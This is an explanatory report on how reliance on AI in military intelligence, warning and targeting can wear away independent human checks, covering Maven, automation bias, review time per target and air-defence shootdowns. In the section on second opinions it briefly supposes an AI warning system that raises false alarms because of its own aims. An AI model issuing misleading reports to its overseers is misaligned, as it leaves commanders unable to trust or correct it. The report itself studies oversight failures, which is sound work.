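# How deference to AI intelligence in a crisis can erode independent human analysis

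## What does an independent check on AI intelligence consist of?

Intelligence, in the government sense, is the work of finding out what other states and armed groups can do and intend to do, so that leaders can decide how to respond. Leaders almost never see a threat for themselves. In *AI and Expertise*, an article from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes decision-makers as delegating both their senses and the interpretation of what those senses gather to an intelligence service.

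Intelligence services now hand some of their work to AI systems. In a war or crisis, a faction (a state, alliance or other organised side in a conflict that makes its own decisions about threats) may come to rely on such a system to assess the enemy, even without fully trusting it. If the faction then loses the people, evidence and working habits it needs to assess the enemy without AI, nobody on its side can tell a correct warning from a mistaken or manipulated one. How well a human check protects against this depends on what the human does and where the human's information comes from.

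### From collection to decision

The US Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides intelligence work into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. In an invented example, a government fears that its neighbour is preparing an attack. During planning, political leaders make finding out a priority. During collection, the intelligence services point satellites at the neighbour's bases, intercept its radio traffic, question human sources and read its newspapers. A satellite photographs an empty garage where a missile brigade used to park.

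AI can influence intelligence work as early as the choice of what to photograph. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery and maps, describes a planned service that would continuously offer the agency's collection managers options for tasking satellites, based on the satellites' capabilities, standing needs and current events. If nobody photographs a garage, analysts will have no image of it to examine later, so advice at this step affects every later one.

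During processing, staff decode messages, translate broadcasts and prepare images so that analysts can use them. Agencies bring in machines mainly because of the volume of material. NGA expects its data may triple within five to ten years. Its Maven programme uses computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures, to find and label objects in imagery and video and to direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, expects AI to do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster". In the invented case, software would probably detect the empty garage before any person did.

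Analysis has traditionally depended on people. An analyst asks whether the brigade has left for an exercise, for maintenance or for war, compares the photograph with the radio traffic, and writes a judgment. Warning is part of this step, and the official outline has analysts alert leaders to developments abroad when appropriate. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, edit them and compare drafts with the agency's standards of analysis. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also quotes Ellis's promise that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and reports that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. NGA has a separate warning programme, ASPEN, which builds a baseline of an adversary's habits to anticipate a launch.

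Finished reports then go to leaders, and here too a machine can already do the whole job. NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said in June 2025 that the agency puts a label reading "machine-generated GEOINT" on products made without human involvement, and that the readers who need to know this include the president. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* describes a grid on the label that shows whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. Whitworth said a human may still need to double-check products used for warning, targeting and the safety of navigation.

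Evaluation, the last step in the intelligence cycle, takes place alongside all the others. Intelligence services ask their readers whether the reports were accurate and timely. The decision is not part of the cycle. A president or commander makes it, perhaps with a decision-support system, which is software that analyses information or recommends actions while a human formally decides.

Each hand-over between steps gives a person a chance to review the material and raise objections. Some practitioners would like fewer hand-overs. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), in a CIA journal, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time and adapt to each other. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who are building an intelligence team around AI, goes further and merges the handling of sources with judgment. In their design, the software sorts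 and flags incoming items in bulk, and the analyst accepts a flag, challenges it or adds context. Every item carries a record of where it came from and who decided what about it.

That record could make checking easier than it was when an analyst's reasons stayed in the analyst's head, but it also means that the analyst starts from what the software flagged. The same practitioners leave judgment to people because a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. Asking the AI to justify its warning may be useful, but the answer is more output from the same system.

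### The five parts of independent capacity

An independent check is any test of an AI's assessment whose result the AI does not shape. To check an important warning, a faction must be able to reach a usable threat assessment with people, evidence and methods that do not depend on that AI. This independent analytic capacity has five parts: separate evidence, skilled people, a method of their own, enough time, and standing to be heard. A faction can lose the check by losing any one part, because the parts do not substitute for one another. For example, more analysts do not make up for missing evidence.

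A false alarm in 1980 shows how separate evidence can expose a machine's error. On 3 June a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes the command had sent its crews to their aircraft to start engines. Displays at the Pentagon's command centre later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Yet NORAD, the command responsible for detecting an attack, judged that there was none, because the radars and satellites showed nothing. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a minicomputer passing data to the command centres had been putting stray 2s into a message that should have held only zeroes. A 46-cent chip was reportedly at fault, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M.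 Phone Call*. The duty officers could compare the false count with sensor indications on the same boards, and the absence of any indications revealed the error. If the faulty machine had generated both, the officers would have had nothing to check the count against.

The US military made this kind of comparison a rule called "dual phenomenology," which requires two different sources, in practice infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an incoming missile before a retaliatory launch. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, explain how AI can undo this safeguard. Chinese military researchers have worked on systems that combine readings from many sensors into one assessment. This reduces the effect of any one sensor's errors, and the system keeps working if a sensor fails. But an operator who sees only the combined assessment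 effectively has one source. They may be unable to trace the assessment back to the radar or the satellite, and under time pressure they may prefer one confident answer to comparing two. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks the dual safeguard, though they grant that outsiders cannot judge this with high confidence. Combining sensors this way can weaken the check whether or not they are right about China.

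*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) requires an AI tool to cite its source documents, so that an analyst can open the originals and recreate the finding. Checking the originals catches invented and garbled quotations. It is less likely to reveal omissions, because an analyst who follows the tool's citations reads only what the tool cited.

An independent check requires people who can interpret the raw evidence themselves. If an intelligence service stores every raw radar image but its last trained image readers have retired, the remaining staff cannot tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck and can only reread the AI's label. Whitworth spoke of NGA employees with more than 40 years of service and an intuition for the work, and wants them to coach the models. These are also the people who could notice a model's mistake. The philosopher Benjamin Lange warns in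 *Epistemic Deference to AI* that a specialist who consistently defers to a machine may become a "passive conduit" for its decisions and lose the skill to challenge them.

Analysts have a method of their own when they can reason from evidence to a judgment without relying on the AI's reasoning. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance team reporting that an espionage suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over at the side of the road. An AI summary that the suspect drove "evasively" would replace these observations with a conclusion. An analyst who starts from that summary will look for the contact the suspect was trying to protect, whereas the three observations might also lead the analyst to ask whether the driver was lost, or was the suspect at all. A similar problem could arise with the CIA's planned AI coworkers. If one model both drafted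 a judgment and graded it against the agency's standards, a mistake in its understanding of the enemy could go uncorrected in both steps, and the analyst would see a draft that had passed review.

A check that is sound in every other way can still fail if it takes too long. In the 1980 alert, the officers on duty suspected a false alarm from the beginning, but the formal procedure was slower. The Pentagon's display lit up twelve minutes after the first false count at Strategic Air Command. The duty officer then called the conference that led to NORAD's formal assessment, and the alert ended after 33 minutes. If leaders had been forced to choose within ten minutes, the same radars and officers would have produced the same correct assessment too late to affect the decision.

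Finally, someone with power over the decision has to hear the objection. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances that is teaching US intelligence staff that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent. The campaign is political and doesn't involve AI. But if the president has already repeated an AI's warning in public, an analyst at such an agency who has good evidence that the AI mistook an exercise for an attack may keep it to herself, and outsiders can't tell her silence from agreement.

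### Deference that can be revised and deference that cannot

Deference means accepting an assessment because of its source, without examining the evidence for it. This is not wrong in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and a president who reads a daily intelligence briefing defers to the thousands of people behind it. Refusing to defer also has risks, since a faction that ignores a good warning system may miss an attack.

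The philosophical case for deferring completely to AI is stronger than it may sound. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out this case as AI preemptionism, the view that the output of a reliable AI should replace the user's own reasons. If an AI has a better track record than you do, you can expect to do worse by overruling it or splitting the difference than by going along with it. Deference is also appealing because some systems lack human fatigue and some human biases.

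Lange still rejects the view. A source with an excellent record can lack a fact that the user has, and its record may lead the user to assume that it has already considered that fact. An AI also shows few of the signs, such as hesitation or self-doubt, that help people notice when a human expert is out of their depth. And a doctor who drops their own diagnosis for an unexplained AI verdict is left with no reasons. Lange instead proposes that users defer by default and treat the AI's output as a weighty reason among others. They would withhold or revisit deference when the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees, or when they have independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

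These four conditions offer a practical way to tell reasonable deference from dangerous deference, which is to ask whether somebody in the faction could notice when each one holds. This is harder in wartime than in a hospital, where the patient's recovery or a biopsy eventually settles who was right. A new war may be unlike anything the developers tested the system on. Recurring errors show up only if someone compares past warnings with what happened. Disagreement from a comparable source requires having such a source, and a second AI fed the same data is a poor candidate. Independent reasons require independent evidence. A faction with all five parts of analytic capacity can sensibly defer to its AI heavily, because it would find out if it had to stop. Without them, its commanders may behave the same way on an ordinary day, with equal trust in the same system, but they would have no way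 to find out that they should stop deferring.

Lange concedes that the account is demanding and that few current AI systems easily meet its requirements. There is a numerical answer to the further objection that keeping human analysts as a check helps little because they are often worse than the AI.

### What a second opinion is worth

This example uses invented figures. In a tense period, the probability that an attack is under way is 10%. The AI raises the alarm in 90% of cases when there is an attack and in 10% of cases when there isn't. Of 1,000 such situations, 100 are real attacks and produce 90 alarms, and the other 900 also produce 90 alarms. The probability of an attack after an alarm is therefore 50%.

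Suppose human analysts now judge the case for themselves, and they agree with the alarm in 70% of real cases and 20% of false ones. They are clearly worse than the AI on both counts. Yet they confirm 63 of the 90 true alarms and only 18 of the 90 false ones, so when they agree, the probability of attack is 63 out of 81, or 78%. When they disagree, it falls to 27%. A second opinion can therefore be worth having even if it is less accurate than the first, as long as it is wrong on different occasions.

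A report's likelihood ratio measures how much the report should move a leader's estimate. It is how many times more probable the report is if the threat is real than if it is not. The ratio is 90/10, or 9, for the AI's alarm and 70/20, or 3.5, for the analysts' agreement. The odds of attack start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 9 gives 1 to 1 after the alarm, and multiplying again by 3.5 gives 3.5 to 1 after the analysts agree.

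Suppose instead that the analysts copy the AI's answer nine times in ten, because they are tired or rushed, or because they trust machine advice more than its accuracy warrants (the tendency known as automation bias). The likelihood ratio of their agreement is then

(c + (1 − c)h) / (c + (1 − c)f)

where c is the share of cases in which they copy, h is the probability that they agree with the alarm on their own judgment when the attack is real, and f is the probability that they agree on their own judgment when it is not. An analyst who copies always agrees, whatever the truth, which is why c appears by itself both above and below the line. With c at 0.9, h at 0.7 and f at 0.2, the ratio is 0.97/0.92, about 1.05. Agreement lifts the probability of attack from 50% to 51%.

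The human check matters most when the AI's alarms are no longer informative. If a system raises the alarm whether or not there is an attack, because of a fault, enemy tampering or aims of its own, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of attack stays at 10%. If analysts who judge for themselves agree with the alarm, the probability rises to 28%, so even when they are mistaken, the leader still has good reason to doubt that an attack is under way. If the analysts copy the AI nine times in ten, their agreement raises the probability only to about 10.5%.

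| Share of cases in which analysts copy the AI | Probability of attack if they agree, AI with the 90/10 record | Probability of attack if they agree, AI that always raises the alarm | Share of false alarms to which they object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 28% | 80% |
| 25% | 66% | 18% | 60% |
| 50% | 59% | 14% | 40% |
| 75% | 54% | 11% | 20% |
| 90% | 51% | 10.5% | 8% |
| 100% | 50% | 10% | 0% |

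When analysts copy the AI only half the time, their agreement loses about two-thirds of what it could add to a good AI's warning. The calculations also favor the analysts by assuming that their own errors are unrelated to the AI's. If both work from the same doctored photograph, they will tend to be wrong together, and the value of their agreement will be lower than the value in the first row even if nobody copies.

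Copying does not make the AI's warning any less reliable, so a leader who knew that the analysts were copying could ignore them and be no worse off than with the AI alone. A leader who mistakes copied agreement for independent agreement will put the probability that the warning is true at 78%, when the right figure is 51%. If the AI has also begun to raise the alarm whatever the truth, and the leader still goes by its old record, the leader will still believe 78%, but the right figure falls to 10.5%.

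Copying the AI also makes dissent rarer. Analysts who judge for themselves object to 30% of true alarms and 80% of false ones. If they copy the AI nine times in ten, they object to only 3% and 8%. Each objection carries as much information as before, but the leader hears about 8 objections per 100 false alarms instead of 80. The agency's own statistics could easily lead a manager to mistake this for progress. With the 90/10 system, analysts who work independently agree with 45% of its alarms. Copying nine times in ten raises that to more than 94%, which the manager could take as proof that the AI has become reliable.

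McMahon argues that the human analyst must remain responsible for an assessment and answer for it to decision-makers. That establishes whom to hold to account after a mistake, but it gives a leader very little help in judging beforehand whether reported missiles are real. A human signature alone is not a check, because it doesn't show whether the analyst worked through separate evidence or copied the AI's output.

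## How does the speed of AI analysis squeeze out human checking?

An analyst who wants to judge independently may still copy the AI for lack of time, even if nobody has decided to end human checking. Software multiplies the items that need a judgment while the number of reviewers stays roughly the same, so reviewers have less time for each item. They start to check only a sample, and later approve most of what reaches them. Eventually their commander may think waiting for them is more dangerous than acting without them.

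### More output than reviewers can examine

When people took the first look at every image, the shortage of analysts also limited the number of findings they had to check. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and the unwatched footage produced no targets or warnings to review. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Software that analyses all of this material can flag every parked lorry for someone to confirm.

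Adding human reviewers is harder than generating more detections, and AI analysis software appeals partly because it lets a smaller team do the same work. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military. It puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map, where AI models label possible targets. Users can then compare available weapons and order a strike from the same screen.

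### What the Maven figures count

The often-repeated claim that Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through exercises ranging from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. This compares exercises with a war, and it measures efficiency rather than how many mistakes each team caught.

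Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) covered a speech in which Frank Whitworth of NGA repeated the comparison. In 2026 Tech Brew applied it to the war in Iran, writing that AI "apparently" reduced the targeting team there to about 20, but Probasco had published that figure eighteen months before the war began.

The figure of 1,000 targets in a day comes from the Iran campaign, which began on 28 February 2026. Its best source is the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, the transcript of a Pentagon briefing two days later. General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, said that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. His count included all targets struck, whether people or software had found them. He also credited months, and in some cases years, of planning and mentioned hundreds of "pre-planned targets". An Israeli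 official told the Wall Street Journal that the US and Israel had spent thousands of hours on a joint target list, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US targets numerous Iranian military assets in first day of operation*.

Some later accounts give the AI more of the credit. Citing the Washington Post, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the US command used Maven and the language model Claude to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. But according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Post reported that the system suggested hundreds. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviewed the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote the book *Project Maven*. She said the 1,000 strikes were not necessarily because of AI, although the command itself says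 that AI cut some tasks from days or hours to seconds.

The claim of 5,000 targets a day has the weakest support. Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to Manson's book. CSIS reports a related passage, in which an anonymous NGA official credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS also describes the 1,000 targets of the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven. Five times 1,000 is 5,000, so 5,000 is probably the number of targets the system could process in a day. The campaign's average was far lower. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), from the US command for the Middle East, lists more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April, or about 340 a day over 38 days.

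### Minutes per item

A simple formula gives the time that human reviewers can spend on each item:

minutes per item = (reviewers × minutes in a shift × share of the shift spent on review) / items per day

Suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift and do nothing but review. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day, which is 14.4 minutes per item at 1,000 items a day and 2.9 minutes at 5,000. This calculation combines the staff of an exercise with the tempo of a war, so it does not estimate how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. It also overstates the time available, because it assumes no breaks and only one reviewer per item.

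The table also includes two daily rates from Ukraine. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. The last two columns are based on an assumed 30 minutes for a proper check.

| Items per day | Minutes per item for 20 reviewers | Share of items that can get a 30-minute check | Reviewers needed to check every item for 30 minutes |
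|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 206 | 100% | 3 |
| 267 | 54 | 100% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 48% | 42 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 10% | 209 |

The same 20 people could easily check everything in full at the Ukrainian tempos, but they could not do so at 1,000 items a day. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, which would leave each of 20 reviewers 72 seconds per decision.

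Preparation before a war can relieve some of this pressure. If the American and Israeli planners spent 3,000 hours on their list, they had an hour and a half for each of the roughly 2,000 targets their forces struck in the first days. Some of that time could have gone into checking. But a prepared list runs out or goes out of date, and during the fighting planners must reassess any launchers that have moved.

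### From sampling to approval

Reviewers who cannot check everything have to choose what to check. At 5,000 items a day, the 20 reviewers could give 480 of them a 30-minute check. If they chose at random and 1% of the AI's items were wrong, their sample would almost certainly include at least one of the 50 mistakes, and about five on average. Random checks are a good way to learn how often the system fails, but they do much less to protect the people under any particular strike, because about 45 of the 50 mistakes would still go through.

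Reviewers may well start with the items that the AI ranks as most important or least certain, so the AI influences which of its own outputs people examine. Reviewers may never see a mistake that it reports with high confidence, and the errors they do find will give a misleading picture of the outputs they haven't checked.

Instead of sampling, reviewers can look briefly at every item, but this can turn into routine approval. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Many of those detections may have been obviously right, so the quote doesn't show that the officer accepted false ones. But an outsider could not tell whether the officer was checking the detections or copying Maven's answers. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House worries that approving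 targets could become "a mere formality".

Once checks are short, a commander can make a reasonable-looking case for dropping them. Suppose that acting on a false report would cause 1,000 units of harm, that the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and that a 30-minute check catches 60% of its errors. The check prevents 30 units of harm on average (0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000). If each minute of delay causes half a unit of harm, the wait causes 15 units and the check is worth making. If the enemy speeds up and each minute of delay causes 2 units, the wait causes 60, and skipping the check does less harm on average.

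Shortening the check may not make it worthwhile. If a two-minute look catches only 5% of errors, it prevents 2.5 units of harm, but the delay causes 4. No check now seems worth the delay, even though the AI is just as unreliable as it was before the enemy sped up.

The weak point in this argument is the 5% error rate, which the commander can know only from earlier checks. When the checks stop, nobody updates it. Mistaken approvals are also harder to notice than harmful delays. If a launcher drives away while an analyst is still comparing photographs, everyone in the room knows the delay let it escape, but a mistaken approval may not come to light for weeks.

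### Pressure from a rival's speed

The danger of delay depends partly on how fast the enemy acts, so it is hard for one side to slow down alone. Klare reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran campaign, said AI tools help leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, told Manson: "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." US policy also adds time pressure in peacetime by requiring the military to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

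A faction can often see how fast its rival acts, but it has much less idea how carefully the rival checks its analysis. If one side doubles its tempo by cutting reviews short, the other sees the faster tempo and may conclude that it has to match it. Both could end up checking less than either wanted, even if the faster side was making more mistakes. Pentagon officials described the end point to Manson as a war in which both sides use AI at speeds "faster than humans can think".

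The pressure is strongest where minutes decide the outcome, as in missile defence or the pursuit of a moving launcher, but the same can't be assumed of a whole war. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. A slower campaign might have gone no better, but the fast one doesn't support the idea that a side wins by choosing more targets per hour.

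### Why a strategic warning differs from a target list

A strategic warning is a judgment that an enemy is about to do something on the scale of an invasion or a nuclear attack. An AI might produce only a handful of these in a crisis, compared with thousands of targets, so a backlog of unchecked items should be less of a problem, although each warning takes far longer to check.

To confirm a target, an analyst may only need to establish that a vehicle is a missile launcher and that it is still there, which a fresh image can sometimes show in minutes. Some targets need slower research; out-of-date intelligence reportedly led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Warning of an attack usually depends on what the enemy's leaders intend, which no image can show. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says it would be very difficult for the United States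 to tell whether a Chinese exercise around Taiwan was cover for an invasion. She thinks AI could help by finding patterns that predict an attack.

To check such a prediction, analysts would have to compare the ships' fuel and ammunition with what an exercise requires, look at how earlier exercises unfolded, and work out what else could explain each sign. Twenty analysts with six hours can put 120 hours of work into one warning, but adding people doesn't make all evidence available sooner. If the next useful satellite pass is eight hours away, twice as many analysts would still have to wait eight hours for it. In the false missile alert of 1980, officers could quickly tell that the display was wrong because the radars and satellites they needed were already monitoring for missiles.

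Even a single warning can require a large volume of checking, because it may rest on thousands of smaller machine judgments about ships, vehicles and radio signals. If it rests on 5,000 of them, the same 20 analysts, dividing the work, have less than a minute and a half for each within the six hours. They could debate the conclusion carefully and still miss a consistent error in the detections it rests on.

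Sampling is of limited use here. An air force can learn from a sample that 1% of its targets are wrong and improve its procedures, but a president facing one warning needs to know whether that warning is right. Because a mistaken warning could start a war, leaders have reason to spend longer checking a warning than they would a single target. Whether they have time depends on how soon the attack would come.

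### What experiments find about time pressure

Research is divided on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice. Rice and colleagues (2008) found more dependence on automation under time limits, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found less reliance in time-critical conditions. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), who contrast the two studies in *Stuck on Suggestions*, suggest that the effect may depend on the task and the setting. Both results are plausible, because people in a hurry have less attention left for their own reasoning and may accept advice without examining it, but they can also save time by ignoring it and going with a first impression.

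Rosbach and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 28 trained pathology experts. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the loss of accuracy that time pressure had caused when they worked alone. But at a rate of about 7%, experts gave up a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

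Under time pressure, these reversals left the experts' final answers further from the truth, but the reversals did not become more frequent. The researchers also modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The two had nearly equal influence. Time pressure increased the AI's weight, although the expert's own estimate still counted slightly more. A military that only counted how often its reviewers gave in to bad advice could therefore miss the effect of haste.

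More experienced experts depended less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. These findings come from a small group doing one medical task online, with no enemy trying to fool them. Participants always did the round with AI second, so practice may have affected the results.

The experiment closest to intelligence work gives a more favourable picture of AI. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 30 participants into a group with an AI tool and a group without one. Everyone used the same 50 news articles to brief a military leader on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Governments disagreed about who was responsible. About a third of the articles were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were distractions that contained the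 words "Syria" and "poison gas".

The tool, deepCOM, answered questions in ordinary language and showed its sources. It also summarised articles and highlighted names, places and dates. Participants had to support each answer with at least one source, then judge how probable a series of statements was. Under time pressure, the group with the tool wrote better assessments and gave probability estimates closer to those of experts, but its members were no more confident in their sources than participants without it.

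The study supports giving hurried analysts an AI tool that works, but it doesn't show how well they would notice one that had failed. It also doesn't show whether haste increases reliance on the tool, because the groups had the same amount of time and differed in whether they had the tool. The test was small, with 30 people and 50 public articles, and one of the four researchers works for the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Nitzl and colleagues see limits to AI where information is ambiguous or contradictory, as it often is in a crisis.

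### When speed leaves more time for checking

In a crisis, leaders will often have to decide within the hour, no matter what their analysts do. The realistic alternative to an AI summary may then be a pile of unread reports, and even a rushed human check of the summary could be better than no analysis. Supporters of Maven go further and argue that fast software gives people more time to think. In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said his teams used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it.

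Those figures are rough, but the benefit could be large. In a 12-hour shift, 3% is about 22 minutes. If software halved the time spent gathering data, and analysts spent all the saved time on analysis, they would have more than six hours for it, 17 times as much as before. A team could then take on ten times as many items and still give each one more thought.

The benefit disappears if output grows even faster. A tenfold gain followed by a fivefold gain would produce 50 times as many items, and each would get about a third of the analysis it used to. Cutting staff has the same effect. If 20 people replaced 2,000 and produced the same output, each item would get about a sixth of the analysis it used to.

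Officials say people still do the thinking. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described a team in which software processes the data and "you always have the human who will analyze the situation", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that the military mainly used it to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that targeting remained human-driven. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how much time people had for their analysis.

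Maven's early record in Somalia, where the US military first used it in the field, is mixed. Kraus recounts that during a live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, though more than half of its detections were wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that this early use of AI reduced civilian harm. Today's systems are much better, so their effect could differ.

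The time AI saves will go into checking only if someone protects it. Commanders would need to limit how many items they send for review, or add reviewers as the number grows, and not use the free hours as a reason to cut staff. The extra time helps only if reviewers also have separate evidence and the authority to hold an item back. The faction also needs to agree in advance how long it can wait, or the person most afraid of delay may decide.

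Current incentives mostly favour output. Feldstein told O'Connor that militaries use these targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Probasco reports that the general who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps judged its developers by targeting efficiency. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour also counts decisions to dismiss a target, but with 72 seconds for each decision, reviewers could reject little beyond what looked wrong at first sight.

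## Do officers and analysts trust AI advice too much?

In the few experiments on military personnel, American cadets rarely followed wrong advice from an AI, and Israeli soldiers were warier of intelligence from a machine than from a human officer. Researchers call such wariness algorithm aversion when it leads people to reject automated advice that is better than their own judgment. These findings differ from the assumption of many legal and ethical writers on military AI that even reviewers with plenty of time will accept an AI's assessment without examining it. Reviewers may still do so, and a military can suffer from both algorithm aversion and its opposite, automation bias. It can also come to depend on an AI that most of its officers distrust.

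### How automation bias works

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments for them. The computer was highly reliable, but its users missed events that it failed to flag (omission errors) and followed its wrong recommendations even when the instruments contradicted them (commission errors). Cummings (2004) applied the idea to computer systems that support urgent decisions.

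People rely on automation partly to save attention. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes automation bias as handing too many mental tasks to a machine, even despite contradictory evidence. In 2016, after testing Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, the company's then president, Jon McNeill, wrote that he had driven past his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts this episode and cites research in which drivers who began with a very capable system carried their trust over to other systems. Analysts could do the same when their agency replaces a familiar model with a new one.

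People can also trust a machine's output more than the evidence behind it justifies. Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that people question data-driven targeting systems less because they see them as neutral and objective. At Britain's Post Office, a faulty accounting system that did not use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers. Officials were more willing to believe that hundreds of managers had stolen money than that the software was wrong.

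Fear of blame can also lead officers to defer to AI. An officer who wrongly overrules the AI has made that mistake alone, while one who follows bad advice can blame the system. But the same fear could make officers avoid AI in some situations, because they may dread explaining why they killed civilians on a machine's advice.

Better systems can make their users less watchful. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The likely reason is that checking a good system rarely turns up a mistake. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each item will come across a mistake about every 5 hours if the AI is wrong once in 10 items, and about every 50 hours if it is wrong once in 100.

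Automation bias can increase even as total mistakes fall. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the errors of an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, but only 20% of the errors of a second AI that is wrong 1% of the time. They would miss 4 errors per 100 items with the first system and 0.8 with the second. But if the second system's error rate later rose to 10%, perhaps because an enemy had learned to deceive it, reviewers who still caught only 20% of its errors would miss 8 per 100, twice as many as with the first system.

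### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

Two air-defence disasters often serve as examples, one of too much trust in a machine and the other of too little. They involved similar systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can fire without a human command if their crews choose that setting.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The system had misclassified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the crews faced nine ballistic missiles amid some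 41,000 coalition flights.

At those odds, the software would have to be 4,000 times more likely to label a real missile "missile" than to give a friendly aircraft that label for the label to be right half the time. This is a rough guide, because no single battery saw every flight. The software did better than half, since 9 of the 11 targets that Patriot crews fired on were real missiles and the other 2 were friendly aircraft. The board noted that with so many friendly flights, even very rare failures could end in friendly fire.

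People had a chance to stop at least some of these shootings. In some of the incidents, according to Kahn and colleagues, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human operator confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. But a more sceptical operator might not have done much better, because operators had little separate evidence with which to check the software they had been taught to trust. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and weak communications could leave a battery "very much alone".

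On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The Navy had taught its Aegis crews to rely on their own judgment and warned them that parts of the system could fail. In the usual account, given by Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew, then fighting Iranian vessels, reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

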